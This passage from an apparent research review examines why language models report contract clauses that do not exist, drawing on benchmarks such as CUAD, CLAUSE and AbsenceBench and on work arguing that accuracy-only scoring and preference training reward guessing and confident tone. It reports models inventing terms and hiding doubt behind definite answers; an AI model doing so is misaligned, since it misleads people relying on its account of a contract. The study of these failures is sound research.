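The published F1 and F2 scores are enough to calculate each model's precision and recall. Gemini 2.5 Pro has an F1 of 0.497 and an F2 of 0.604, which give a precision of about 0.38 and a recall of about 0.71. It therefore fully quoted about 880 of the 1,244 marked clauses, and must also have reported about 1,400 clauses in response to the 2,938 questions about absent terms, a false-acceptance rate of about 48%. The same steps give estimates for the other models. All of these estimates assume that Liu and colleagues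 calculated F1 and F2 from the totals over all questions.

| Model | Wrongly answered "no related clause" | Estimated false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 11.0% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.8% | 6% |

The pattern is similar to the one in LegalHalluLens but more extreme. The estimate suggests that Gemma 3 4B missed no clause entirely because it reported a clause almost every time, though Liu and colleagues call the result impressive for a small model. Llama 3.1 8B is an exception to the trade-off between missing clauses and inventing them, because it did badly on both.

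GPT-4.1's estimated rate was 20% and GPT-5.2's measured rate was 11.8%, but the prompts were different, and the prompt can affect how readily a model answers. The lower rate is therefore not enough to conclude that newer models invent less.

### The 19 contracts without a governing-law clause

Models do well on governing law in these tests, but the scores say little about contracts that lack the clause. Liu and colleagues report F1 scores of around 0.9 or higher for GPT-4.1 mini on simple categories such as governing law. Now take a model that finds all 83 governing-law clauses in the test split and also invents one in each of the other 19 contracts. Its F1 would be

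2 × 83 / (2 × 83 + 19) = 0.897.

A score of 0.9 is thus nearly what a model would get if it never once recognized that the clause was missing.

Tekin does report the errors on those 19 contracts, though for an older kind of system, a RoBERTa model trained on CUAD to mark passages, which cannot write text. Tekin set the model's thresholds aiming to find 90% of the marked passages in each category. At those settings, the model returned at least one passage for 1,335 of the 2,938 absent-term questions, a false-acceptance rate of 45.4%. For six clause types, including minimum purchase commitments, it returned a passage for every contract that lacked the clause. For governing law, it made no false acceptances in the 19 contracts.

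Zero errors in 19 is weak evidence of a low error rate. Tekin calculates the upper end of a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion estimated from a small sample. With no errors in n cases, it simplifies to

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96,

which is 16.8% for n = 19. A true rate of about 17% is therefore still compatible with the result. A system that invented a governing-law clause in one of every ten such contracts would have a 13.5% chance of getting through all 19 without an error. To bring the upper limit below 1%, a test would need about 380 contracts without the clause and no errors on any of them. If such contracts are as rare elsewhere as in CUAD's test split, that means collecting about 2,000 contracts.

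The evidence for current language models is only indirect. Yadav and Gurugubelli report that a debate procedure reduced Gemma 4 26B's false-acceptance rate on factual clause types by 5.8 percentage points, so the rate must have been at least 5.8% before. They don't publish a separate rate for governing law, but most of the errors probably concerned it, because nearly every contract has the other two factual types, the document name and the parties. That part of the study used 120 contracts, of which perhaps 20 lacked a governing-law clause, and one or two of those could account for the whole reduction.

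### Altered and deleted text in CLAUSE

CUAD and ContractNLI consist of real contracts, so models can often guess a contract's terms from what is usual in similar contracts. Changing the text makes guessing less useful. For *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to plant about 24,000 flaws in 7,514 modified versions of contracts from the two datasets. The flaws are ambiguous wording, deleted terms, misused terminology, damaged structure, and contradictory provisions. Each of these five kinds is split into two categories, one for conflicts with another part of the contract and one for conflicts with outside law, which makes ten categories in total.

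Deleting a term from a contract can matter as much as adding one. Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, in which the lack of a waiver of consequential damages led to a $14.5 million liability, more than twenty times the fee under the contract. A model that reported a waiver because such contracts often have one would have hidden the risk of that liability.

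In the simplest task, four models had to say whether a document contained any discrepancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recall on the CUAD documents, answering yes for more than 90% of those with a planted flaw. But its precision was only about 49% and its accuracy slightly below 50%. These scores imply that it also answered yes for about 95% of the documents without a planted flaw, so its high recall is not evidence that it noticed the flaws.

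Some of those false alarms may be correct, since real contracts contain ambiguities and drafting errors that nobody planted. The benchmark itself also shows signs of a problem. GPT-4o mini was right on only about a third of the CUAD documents, while random guessing would have been right on half. Weak ability alone would not normally put a model so far below chance.

In another task, which used only modified documents, models had to say whether the flaw conflicted with the contract itself, conflicted with outside law, or created no contradiction. Accuracy on CUAD ranged from 47% to 64%, while always choosing the same kind of conflict would have scored about 50%. When models had to locate the flaws, including one worked example in the prompt generally led them to miss fewer planted flaws but report more that nobody had planted.

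CLAUSE gives weaker evidence about absent terms than the tests on unmodified contracts. Its questions ask whether anything is wrong, without naming a term that may be missing. Language-processing researchers reviewed a sample of the flaws and accepted 98.6% of the sample, but a legal expert confirmed only that the categories were realistic. All four models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Results for newer models

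A limited search in October 2026 found no false-acceptance rate on contracts for any model released since mid-2026. It also found no test in which lawyers graded such a model's answers to questions about terms missing from a contract. The results it found measure only related skills.

The closest test of how often models invent or miss contract terms is in *Breaking Bureaucracy* (Baratov, van Stein and Verberne, 2026). It ran ten open models from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 families on 2,091 pairs of an agreement and a statement from the ContractNLI dataset. The right answer was "not mentioned" for 903 of the pairs, or 43%. The best model, Gemma 4 26B, was right on 81.2% of all pairs, compared with 86.9% for a much older model that the team trained on the dataset. The main results give accuracy over all pairs and separate F1 scores for entailment and contradiction, but none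 for "not mentioned". A model that invents permissions the contract doesn't mention could therefore have the same overall accuracy as one that misses real prohibitions.

Thomson Reuters reports overall contract-understanding scores for some larger models in *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), with 77.2% for Kimi K3 and 69.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. Like the accuracy figure for Gemma, these scores do not separate invented terms from missed ones.

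*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 single clauses from official Japanese model contracts and asked for the risks to a client, points for negotiation and a revised clause. Opus 5.5, which also graded its own answers, covered about 48% of the points on checklists based on the official commentary. The low score mainly reflects omissions, because a model could invent several risks in every answer without lowering it.

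*ContractScrub* is a benchmark for the final review of an agreement before signing. It consists of contracts that experienced lawyers drafted by hand with errors such as misused defined terms. It tests whether a model can find mistakes in existing text, which is different from recognizing that a clause is missing.

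## Why a model supplies a clause the contract lacks

Contracts are easy to predict, and models learn by predicting text, so a model can often produce a plausible term whether or not the contract contains it. Invention is also more likely because the model's general knowledge can outweigh the document, a missing clause leaves no passage to find, and a question such as "What is the governing law?" implies that the contract specifies one. Researchers have studied all four causes, but mostly outside contract review, so applying their results to an invented answer such as "Delaware law, Section 14.2" takes some inference.

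### How much of a contract a model can guess

The best evidence on predictability comes from *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), in which law professors Arbel and Hoffman hid one negotiated clause from readers in each of three real contracts and described a dispute that the clause would settle. In one dispute, a rapper cancels a concert after a fall, and his booking agency still wants its commission. The hidden clause entitled the agency to the commission unless its own gross negligence caused the cancellation. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose one of four outcomes, so random guessing would score 25%.

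Lay readers were right 55% of the time, and the 48 lawyers and judges, who had a median of 18.5 years in practice, 59%. Six models averaged 88%, ranging from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Memorized contracts don't explain the result. In a larger test on 119 commercial contracts, mostly from 2026, six models recovered the hidden clause 87% of the time. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which stopped training in August 2025, did about as well on the 112 contracts filed after that date as on all 119.

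The models were most accurate on standard documents, at 98% for promissory notes and 95% for credit facilities, compared with 61% for indemnification provisions. They were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual market or legal rule, and 59.8% when it departed from that rule. Arbel and Hoffman treat this difference as only suggestive, because they used a model to classify which clauses were usual.

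Much of the models' success did not require the contract's text. Given only the titles of the three original contracts, they still scored 68%. They did as well without the text on two of the contracts, but fell almost to chance on the third, a concert agreement. When Arbel and Hoffman redrafted the contracts to favor the other side, accuracy dropped to 60%. They call the models "excessively obstinate" in their predictions, and estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the contract's wording.

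Arbel and Hoffman see models' ability to recover hidden contract terms as useful to courts. When a contract is silent on the point in dispute, a judge may have to supply a term, and scholars have long assumed that the rest of the text offers little evidence of what the parties would have agreed to. If models can recover hidden terms so well, the text must contain more evidence than scholars assumed. Arbel and Hoffman propose that each side could submit a model's prediction, disclose the model and prompt, and let the judge weigh the prediction like other evidence. Their proposal excludes gaps that the parties left because they disagreed, and they acknowledge that they created every gap in their tests by hiding an existing clause.

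For a question about what the text says, the same ability is a hazard. The chance that a contract contains a clause choosing Delaware law is a product of two factors:

P(clause choosing Delaware | text) = P(clause exists | text) × P(it chooses Delaware | clause exists, text)

The hidden-clause tests measure only the second factor, because the readers knew that a clause was there. A contract reviewer also needs the first factor, which is zero for someone who has the whole supply agreement, however well they can predict the second.

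For a model, the supply agreement is the same kind of input as one of Arbel and Hoffman's contracts, except that nothing in it marks a clause as hidden. "Delaware law" might be a good prediction of what the parties would have written, but it is a fabrication when presented as what they did write. Even the prediction may be poor, because buyers and sellers from different countries sometimes leave out a choice of law when neither will accept the other's.

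One failure in the study resembles the Delaware error. In a dispute over surplus bottles, a follow-up question was what price the manufacturer could charge. The hidden clause let it charge either the current market price or the cost of raw materials plus storage. Of the 84 runs that had answered the main question correctly, none got this right, and 81 chose the contract price listed in Section 1. Arbel and Hoffman think the models chose that price because it was conspicuous. The words "a Delaware corporation" on the first page of the supply agreement could have the same effect, though none of the study's three main disputes depended on a choice of law.

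The models also tended to fail on the same contracts. In the larger test, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.54. If every model had the average error rate of 12.6%, then when one model was wrong, another would also be wrong with probability

0.126 + 0.54 × (1 − 0.126) ≈ 0.60.

A second model that also answers "Delaware" is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears, since both may be relying on the same expectation.

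### When general knowledge competes with the document

Parametric knowledge makes these guesses possible, but it can also conflict with the text of a document. To measure the effect, researchers give a model a passage that contradicts something it learned in training. For example, they might replace "Warsaw" with "London" in a passage stating that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, then ask for Poland's capital.

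In a 2021 experiment, models kept to the memorized answer 47% of the time after researchers swapped a name in the passage. When a 2024 experiment presented the false answer in a fluent passage, models followed the passage 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares both experiments and attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. If so, a clear Section 14.2 choosing Swiss law would usually prevail over a model's expectation of Delaware law.

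But the supply agreement doesn't contradict the expectation of Delaware law, because it doesn't specify a governing law. A model could follow the text over its memory whenever the two disagree and still answer "Delaware" when the text doesn't address the question. General knowledge probably has more influence when the text omits something than when the text contradicts it, but these experiments do not test omissions.

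Following the text closely can also cause a model to answer wrongly. *Three Regimes* reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it was supposed to answer from its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the input included a plausible passage that contradicted the right answer. In the supply agreement, the arbitration clause plausibly suggests New York. Unlike the passages in the experiment, it doesn't state a wrong answer outright, so its effect on the model is probably weaker.

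*Task Matters* (2025) found that models performed worse when a text conflicted with their parametric knowledge, except on tasks that require no knowledge. Copying out a clause may require almost none, but deciding whether a clause amounts to a choice of law does require it. A 2026 keynote paper, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that a passage is less likely to change a model's answer when the fact changes over time or is disputed. Rates measured on capital cities may therefore not apply to contracts. A model has usually never seen the contract in question, so it draws on an expectation about contracts of that type rather than a stored fact.

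### What happens inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal calculations, has traced parts of this competition. Models run many attention mechanisms, called heads, in parallel. According to *Memory vs. Context* (2026), earlier work identified "context heads", which promote the answer in the text, and "memory heads", which promote the memorized one. Later experiments showed that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the text and the model's memory changes slightly. Strengthening one context head therefore does not reliably keep a model to the document.

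Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* that fewer than 5% of attention heads do most of the copying from a long input into the answer. When they disabled those heads, the models could no longer retrieve the information and made up answers. Disabling other heads at random did not have this effect. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) linked unsupported answers in retrieval systems to weak copying combined with a strong contribution from the parts of the model that store knowledge learned in training.

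These experiments show that models invent answers when copying fails, even though the answer is in the text. When a clause is absent, the text has no correct answer to copy, even if copying works. The model might then invent an answer in the same way, or it might copy something nearby, such as "New York". Neither study tested this case.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, examines what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. The researchers traced which internal features, or patterns of activity with a recognizable meaning, influenced the model's output. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers. With an invented name, Michael Batkin, the "can't answer"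 features stay active and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, the model made up a career for him.

The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The researchers think it recognized his name well enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, even though it did not know the answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) reports similar signals in other models. Changing those signals could make a model refuse questions about well-known subjects or invent facts about unknown ones.

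Governing law and Delaware are both very familiar subjects. If familiarity can suppress a model's tendency to decline, it could do so here, even though the contract contains no answer to report. This is a plausible explanation for the confident tone of "Delaware law, Section 14.2", but the evidence is indirect. Both studies tested what models recalled about people and other entities, with no document to check. Anthropic's researchers also say their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

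### A missing clause leaves nothing to find

A model can find a clause by recognizing one passage, but it has to rule out every passage to establish that a clause is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of this problem by giving 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, then asking them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed changes to software code.

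A short computer program could find the missing text perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 score of 71.2%, and GPT-4.1 scored 49.3%. Fu and colleagues then reversed the task for three models by inserting lines from Harry Potter books into the poems and code. The models found added text far more easily than missing text, scoring about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code.

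Fu and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism is the reason, because a deleted line leaves no tokens to attend to. To test this, they put a "missing line" marker wherever they had removed a line.

| Model | F1 without markers | F1 with markers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 52.1% |

The improvement fits the explanation but does not prove it. A marker also shows where to look, which would help any reader even if the explanation were wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91.4% on number sequences without markers, so attention can't make gaps impossible to detect. The models are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

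Contract review is harder than AbsenceBench in that the model has no complete original to compare with the supply agreement, so it has to rely on its expectations of what such agreements contain. But the user asks about one named clause, which is easier than identifying everything that is missing, as the models in AbsenceBench had to do.

A later study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), suggests that naming the item helps. The researchers took accurate clinical notes and either removed a fact or added or altered one. They then had models check the notes against transcripts of the consultations, and measured how often the models rated the flawed note below the accurate one. Chance would give a score of 0.5. Across eight ways of setting up the check, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing ones.

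Rewording the instructions did not fix the problem. Results improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, but the more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with missing facts and wrongly flagged 6.2% of intact notes. The lead author works for Composo, a vendor, and the results come from medicine, so they are only a rough guide to contracts.

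A model that passes a note with a missing fact makes an error much like a false acceptance, because it treats something absent as present. Both improved methods failed when another part of the note restated the missing fact. The supply agreement doesn't state a choice of law anywhere, but its arbitration clause and opening paragraph contain related text that might hide the gap in a similar way.

Imperfect reading and strong expectations can also reinforce each other. Suppose that a fraction p of contracts contain a clause, and that a model overlooks an existing clause with probability m. If the model finds nothing, the chance that the clause exists anyway is

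P(exists | not found) = p × m / (p × m + 1 − p).

In CUAD's test split, 83 of 102 contracts (81%) have a governing-law clause. If a model overlooks 5% of existing clauses and finds none in a contract, there is still an 18% chance that the contract has one. If it overlooks 20%, as might happen in a long document, the chance is 47%. For a most-favored-nation clause, which only 3 of the 102 contracts contain, the chance at the same 20% rate would be 0.6%.

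Models do not explicitly carry out this calculation, and it would not justify naming Delaware even at 47%, because the clause could choose some other law. But it suggests that models are more likely to invent common clauses than rare ones, and more likely to miss rare clauses that are present. Liu and colleagues say one possible reason models reply "no related clause" when there is one is low confidence, which would be reasonable for a clause that contracts seldom contain.

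### Questions that presuppose a clause

The question "What is the governing law?" presupposes that the agreement chooses one, as does CUAD's question about governing law, while "Does the agreement choose a governing law?" does not. A model that answers based on that presupposition will name a law even if the agreement doesn't choose one.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, measured how a question's assumption that something exists affects hallucination by asking models about things that do not exist. They recombined parts of real names and terms into 62,411 new ones, such as the legal terms "contempt bonis" and "reversion nullius", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text. Some questions left existence open, such as "Is there anything called X?", and others assumed it, such as "What does X mean?" They counted any reply that did not abstain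 as a hallucination.

Six widely used small models hallucinated on 16.2% of questions about existence and 33.4% of questions about meaning. Results for invented terms show a much larger gap for some of the other models.

| Model | "Does X exist?" | "What does X mean?" | "When did X originate?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% |
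| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4% | 67.0% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely answered that an invented term existed, but it explained the meaning of more than a third of such terms. So a model can answer correctly when asked directly whether a term exists, and still fail to use that answer when a question assumes the term exists.

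The presupposition can't be the whole explanation, because a question about a term's origin also presupposes that the term exists, and Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always abstained when asked about the origin of invented terms. Jung and Gonen suggest that models invent more when a question allows a wide range of plausible answers. "What is the governing law?" allows only a narrow range, which should reduce invention. But the supply agreement also gives the model two candidate answers, Delaware and New York, while an invented term comes with no candidate dates.

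Training on legal text did not prevent hallucination. SaulLM 7B, a model specialized in law, hallucinated on 89.7% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 63.8% for the general model Mistral 7B. Jung and Gonen also read 64 correct abstentions and found that 17% contained false information about something related. A model could likewise report correctly that the supply agreement has no choice-of-law clause and then misstate the arbitration clause.

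None of these questions came with a document, so it is an inference that wording also affects answers about a supplied contract. The inference is fairly strong because the effect appears in models from several developers. Neutral wording would not eliminate invented clauses, since the models in LegalHalluLens produced them even though the prompt offered "not present" as an answer. Scoring that rewards guessing may also push models to answer, whatever the wording.

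### Separating the causes in one contract

An experiment could show how much each cause contributes. Researchers could delete the choice-of-law clause from contracts, ask a model for the governing law, and then change one factor at a time.

To test whether the model's answer comes from the text, researchers could change the seller's state of incorporation from Delaware to Ohio. If the answer changed to "Ohio law", the model would be drawing on the company description. If it stayed "Delaware law", general expectations about contracts would be the more likely source. To test whether a question that presupposes a clause leads the model to supply one, they could ask half the time whether the agreement chooses a law and half the time which law it chooses.

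When parties remove a section from a contract but want to keep the numbering, drafters often leave a heading such as "14.2 [Reserved]" or "14.2 Intentionally omitted", which marks the gap much as AbsenceBench's markers do. If models invented a deleted clause much less often when such a heading replaced it, that would support the idea that they struggle because a gap contains no text for them to process.

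The studies described so far come close to this design, but none uses it. Roy Choudhury and colleagues deleted terms from real contracts for CLAUSE, but they asked whether anything was wrong with the document, not what the missing term said. Arbel and Hoffman did ask what the missing term said, but they told the models that a term was missing.

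## Why models seldom say that they are unsure

A model that generates "Delaware law, Section 14.2" could have abstained instead, by declining to answer or saying that the document does not settle the question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the best-known explanation of why models seldom abstain. They argue that learning to predict text makes some errors unavoidable at first, and that tests that give no credit for "I don't know" then encourage models to keep guessing.

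"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with a question about the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of its authors. Asked to answer only if it knew the date, DeepSeek-V3 gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

### Errors from learning to predict text

Kalai and colleagues begin their argument with the first stage of training, next-token prediction. They show that even if the training text contains no false statements, the model will still generate some.

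Their proof compares generating a response with the simpler task of judging whether a response is valid. Imagine a test set in which half the responses are valid and half are random errors. A language model can act as the judge if we count a response as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible wrong responses. Let err_iiv be the share of the test set that the model misjudges (the letters stand for "is it valid"), and |V| the number of valid responses. The share of errors in the text it generates, err, then satisfies

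err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration by comparing how much probability the model gives to the responses it classifies as valid with how often those responses occur in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after this stage, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the model misjudges 10% of the test set and δ is close to zero, at least about 19% of its responses will be errors (2 × 0.10 − 2/364).

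Models are most likely to get facts wrong when the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has just finished pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method, which uses the share of observations seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. Models seldom get a famous person's birthday wrong, because the training text repeats it many times.

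The choice of law in a private contract would be such a fact for a model that had to answer from memory, but a model with the whole supply agreement in its context window can read the answer. Kalai and colleagues discuss another cause of errors that fits this case better, which is that the model is bad at the task. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", its answers in ten trials were all 2 or 3, although the word was in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counts letters reliably. A model can also fail to confirm that an 80-page contract contains no choice of law, even with every page in its context window.

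This part of the argument applies only to models that have just finished the first stage of training. A simple program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, therefore says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

### Tests that give no credit for abstaining

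Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response, so a model scores higher on average by guessing than by answering "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for abstaining, though possibly less than for a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

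They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and penalizing errors accordingly. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. Suppose a model is 60% sure that the answer is "Delaware".

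| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for "Delaware" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The scoring rule can also change which model looks best. In an invented example, two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the remaining 40, the first model abstains and the second guesses, getting 10 right. Ordinary scoring gives the first model 60 points and the second 70, so a developer who compares models by accuracy would pick the second. At t = 0.75, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so the first model still scores 60 but the second scores 70 − 30 × 3 = −20.

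*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the argument published in *Nature*, gives a real example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on this set, but it answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains more often and makes far fewer errors.

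The *Nature* version also includes an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. This reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer tracking accuracy would have no reason to adopt it. When the prompt stated a penalty for errors and the scoring applied it, the same procedure improved every model's score. Without the procedure, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

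### Objections to the argument

In contract review, a model can abstain by saying "I'm not sure" or by saying that a term is absent, as in "The agreement contains no choice of law." Ordinary scoring never gives a point for the first reply, but it gives the second a full point if the answer key has no clause. On CUAD, where 70% of the test questions have no annotated answer, ordinary scoring would strongly reward a tendency to say that a term is absent. Scoring therefore explains why models seldom say "I'm not sure" better than it explains why they invent clauses. It explains the invented clauses only if most questions in training and testing have an answer. That is plausible, but the survey of ten benchmarks did not measure it.

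The link between tests and training is also indirect. A benchmark measures a finished model, and Kalai and colleagues did not retrain a model under a different scoring rule to see whether it would abstain more often. They argue, however, that developers use benchmark scores throughout development to choose data, designs and training methods, so the scores affect models even when developers don't train on the benchmarks.

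A model can be confident in a wrong answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points to models that repeat common human misconceptions, perhaps with high confidence. A model that was 95% sure of "Delaware" would give that answer even at t = 0.9. Penalties can discourage an error only if the model has some sign of it, and a strong expectation about what contracts contain may leave no such sign.

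A more technical objection concerns the definition of a fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* builds on a 2024 framework by Kalai and Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) notes that this framework has no independent notion of truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it makes a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version is more flexible because it can treat any set of plausible falsehoods as the errors. The objection matters little in contract review, where the agreement determines which statements are supported.

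The most serious evidence against the proposed remedy comes from Moon (2026), *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Moon told 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) the scoring rule and asked them short factual questions. At t = 0.75, all 12 scored worse than a program that always abstains.

Adding one line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the stakes by increasing the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9 had much less effect. It changed abstention by less than one percentage point when the prompt included this line, and lowered it by 5.5 points when it didn't.

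The models still ignored the threshold almost entirely when Moon gave them the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to submit it. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly, so they probably weren't ignoring it just because they didn't know how likely they were to be right.

Moon's 12 models were small, and the four larger models in the *Nature* experiment did abstain more as the threshold t rose. Kalai and colleagues also want developers to optimize models for such tests, which had not been done for Moon's 12. But when Moon trained one model to follow stated thresholds, it did not consistently apply thresholds it had not seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds abstained more as t rose but still failed a test that Moon had specified in advance.

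### How human preferences reward a confident tone

Developers also train models on comparisons between replies, and this can favor confidence directly. First, a reward model learns to predict which reply people prefer. If r_A and r_B are the rewards it gives to replies A and B, a standard formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The language model learns to produce replies with high rewards, with a penalty of strength β for moving far from the original model. Training to the theoretical optimum would multiply the original odds of reply A over reply B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β), where r_A and r_B are the replies' rewards.

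Even a slight preference among raters for confident replies can have a large effect on how a model answers. In an invented example, raters compare "Delaware law, Section 14.2" with "I found no choice-of-law clause, but I may have missed one." They cannot tell which is right, and choose the confident reply 60% of the time. The difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of the confident reply by about 58. A model that had given the cautious reply 80% of the time would now give the confident one 94% of the time. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the actual shift would be smaller.

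*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), citing earlier work, says that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. If raters checked the answers against the contract, they would prefer the cautious one, and training would reward caution instead. But to be certain which answer was right, they would have to read all 80 pages of the contract. Replacing human raters with language models may not help, because the models tend to favor longer answers and often accept fluent errors as correct.

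The classic evidence that this later training weakens calibration dates from 2023, when OpenAI published charts of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The model was well calibrated before and less so afterward.

Moon found a similar effect in four newer open model families. Their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, measured as average confidence minus accuracy, rose by 9.3 percentage points (95% interval 8.4 to 10.1) between training on sample conversations and training on preferences. The families share much of their training data and methods, so this does not establish how large the effect is in other models. Moon also cites earlier work in which models trained on human feedback looked poorly calibrated until researchers adjusted a single temperature setting. Preference training may therefore distort a model's confidence without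 removing the information it carries about which answers are likely to be correct.

### AbstentionBench and reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models abstain when a question has no good answer. It ran 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or depend on events after the model's training. Others leave out necessary information, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine.

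The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset of unknowable facts to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly better than small ones. Llama 3.1's average recall barely improved from the 8-billion-parameter version to the 405-billion-parameter one.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that training a model to reason made it abstain less. The share of unanswerable questions that the models declined to answer fell by an average of 24%, and it fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning models usually do best. To make the mathematics and science questions unanswerable, the researchers removed the facts given before the final question, much like deleting a clause from a contract. The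 reasoning models often made up the missing facts and used them to solve the problem.

Letting a model reason for longer did not solve the problem. When the researchers raised the limit for one of these models from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its recall stayed the same on one dataset and fell on another. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite final answer, so a user who sees only that answer would not know about the doubt.

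Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training on sample conversations and then on preferences improved recall for most kinds of question. But recall on questions with missing context, the closest match to absent-term questions, dropped sharply after the sample-conversation stage. The final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, reduced recall again. Such a reward works much like ordinary test scoring, so this is some of the most direct support for Kalai and colleagues' argument, though it comes from only one family of models.

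AbstentionBench has two weaknesses as evidence about current models. It used a language model to classify replies as abstentions or not, and that model was right only 88% of the time on a sample that people had labeled. The systems it tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and the two reasoning models were adapted from existing open models. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

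In ContractEval, however, reasoning had a similar effect on Qwen3 8B. With reasoning, the model missed fewer clauses, but its estimated false-acceptance rate more than doubled. Reasoning therefore seems to have made it more likely to report a clause, whether or not the contract contained one.

### "Commit or Abstain?"

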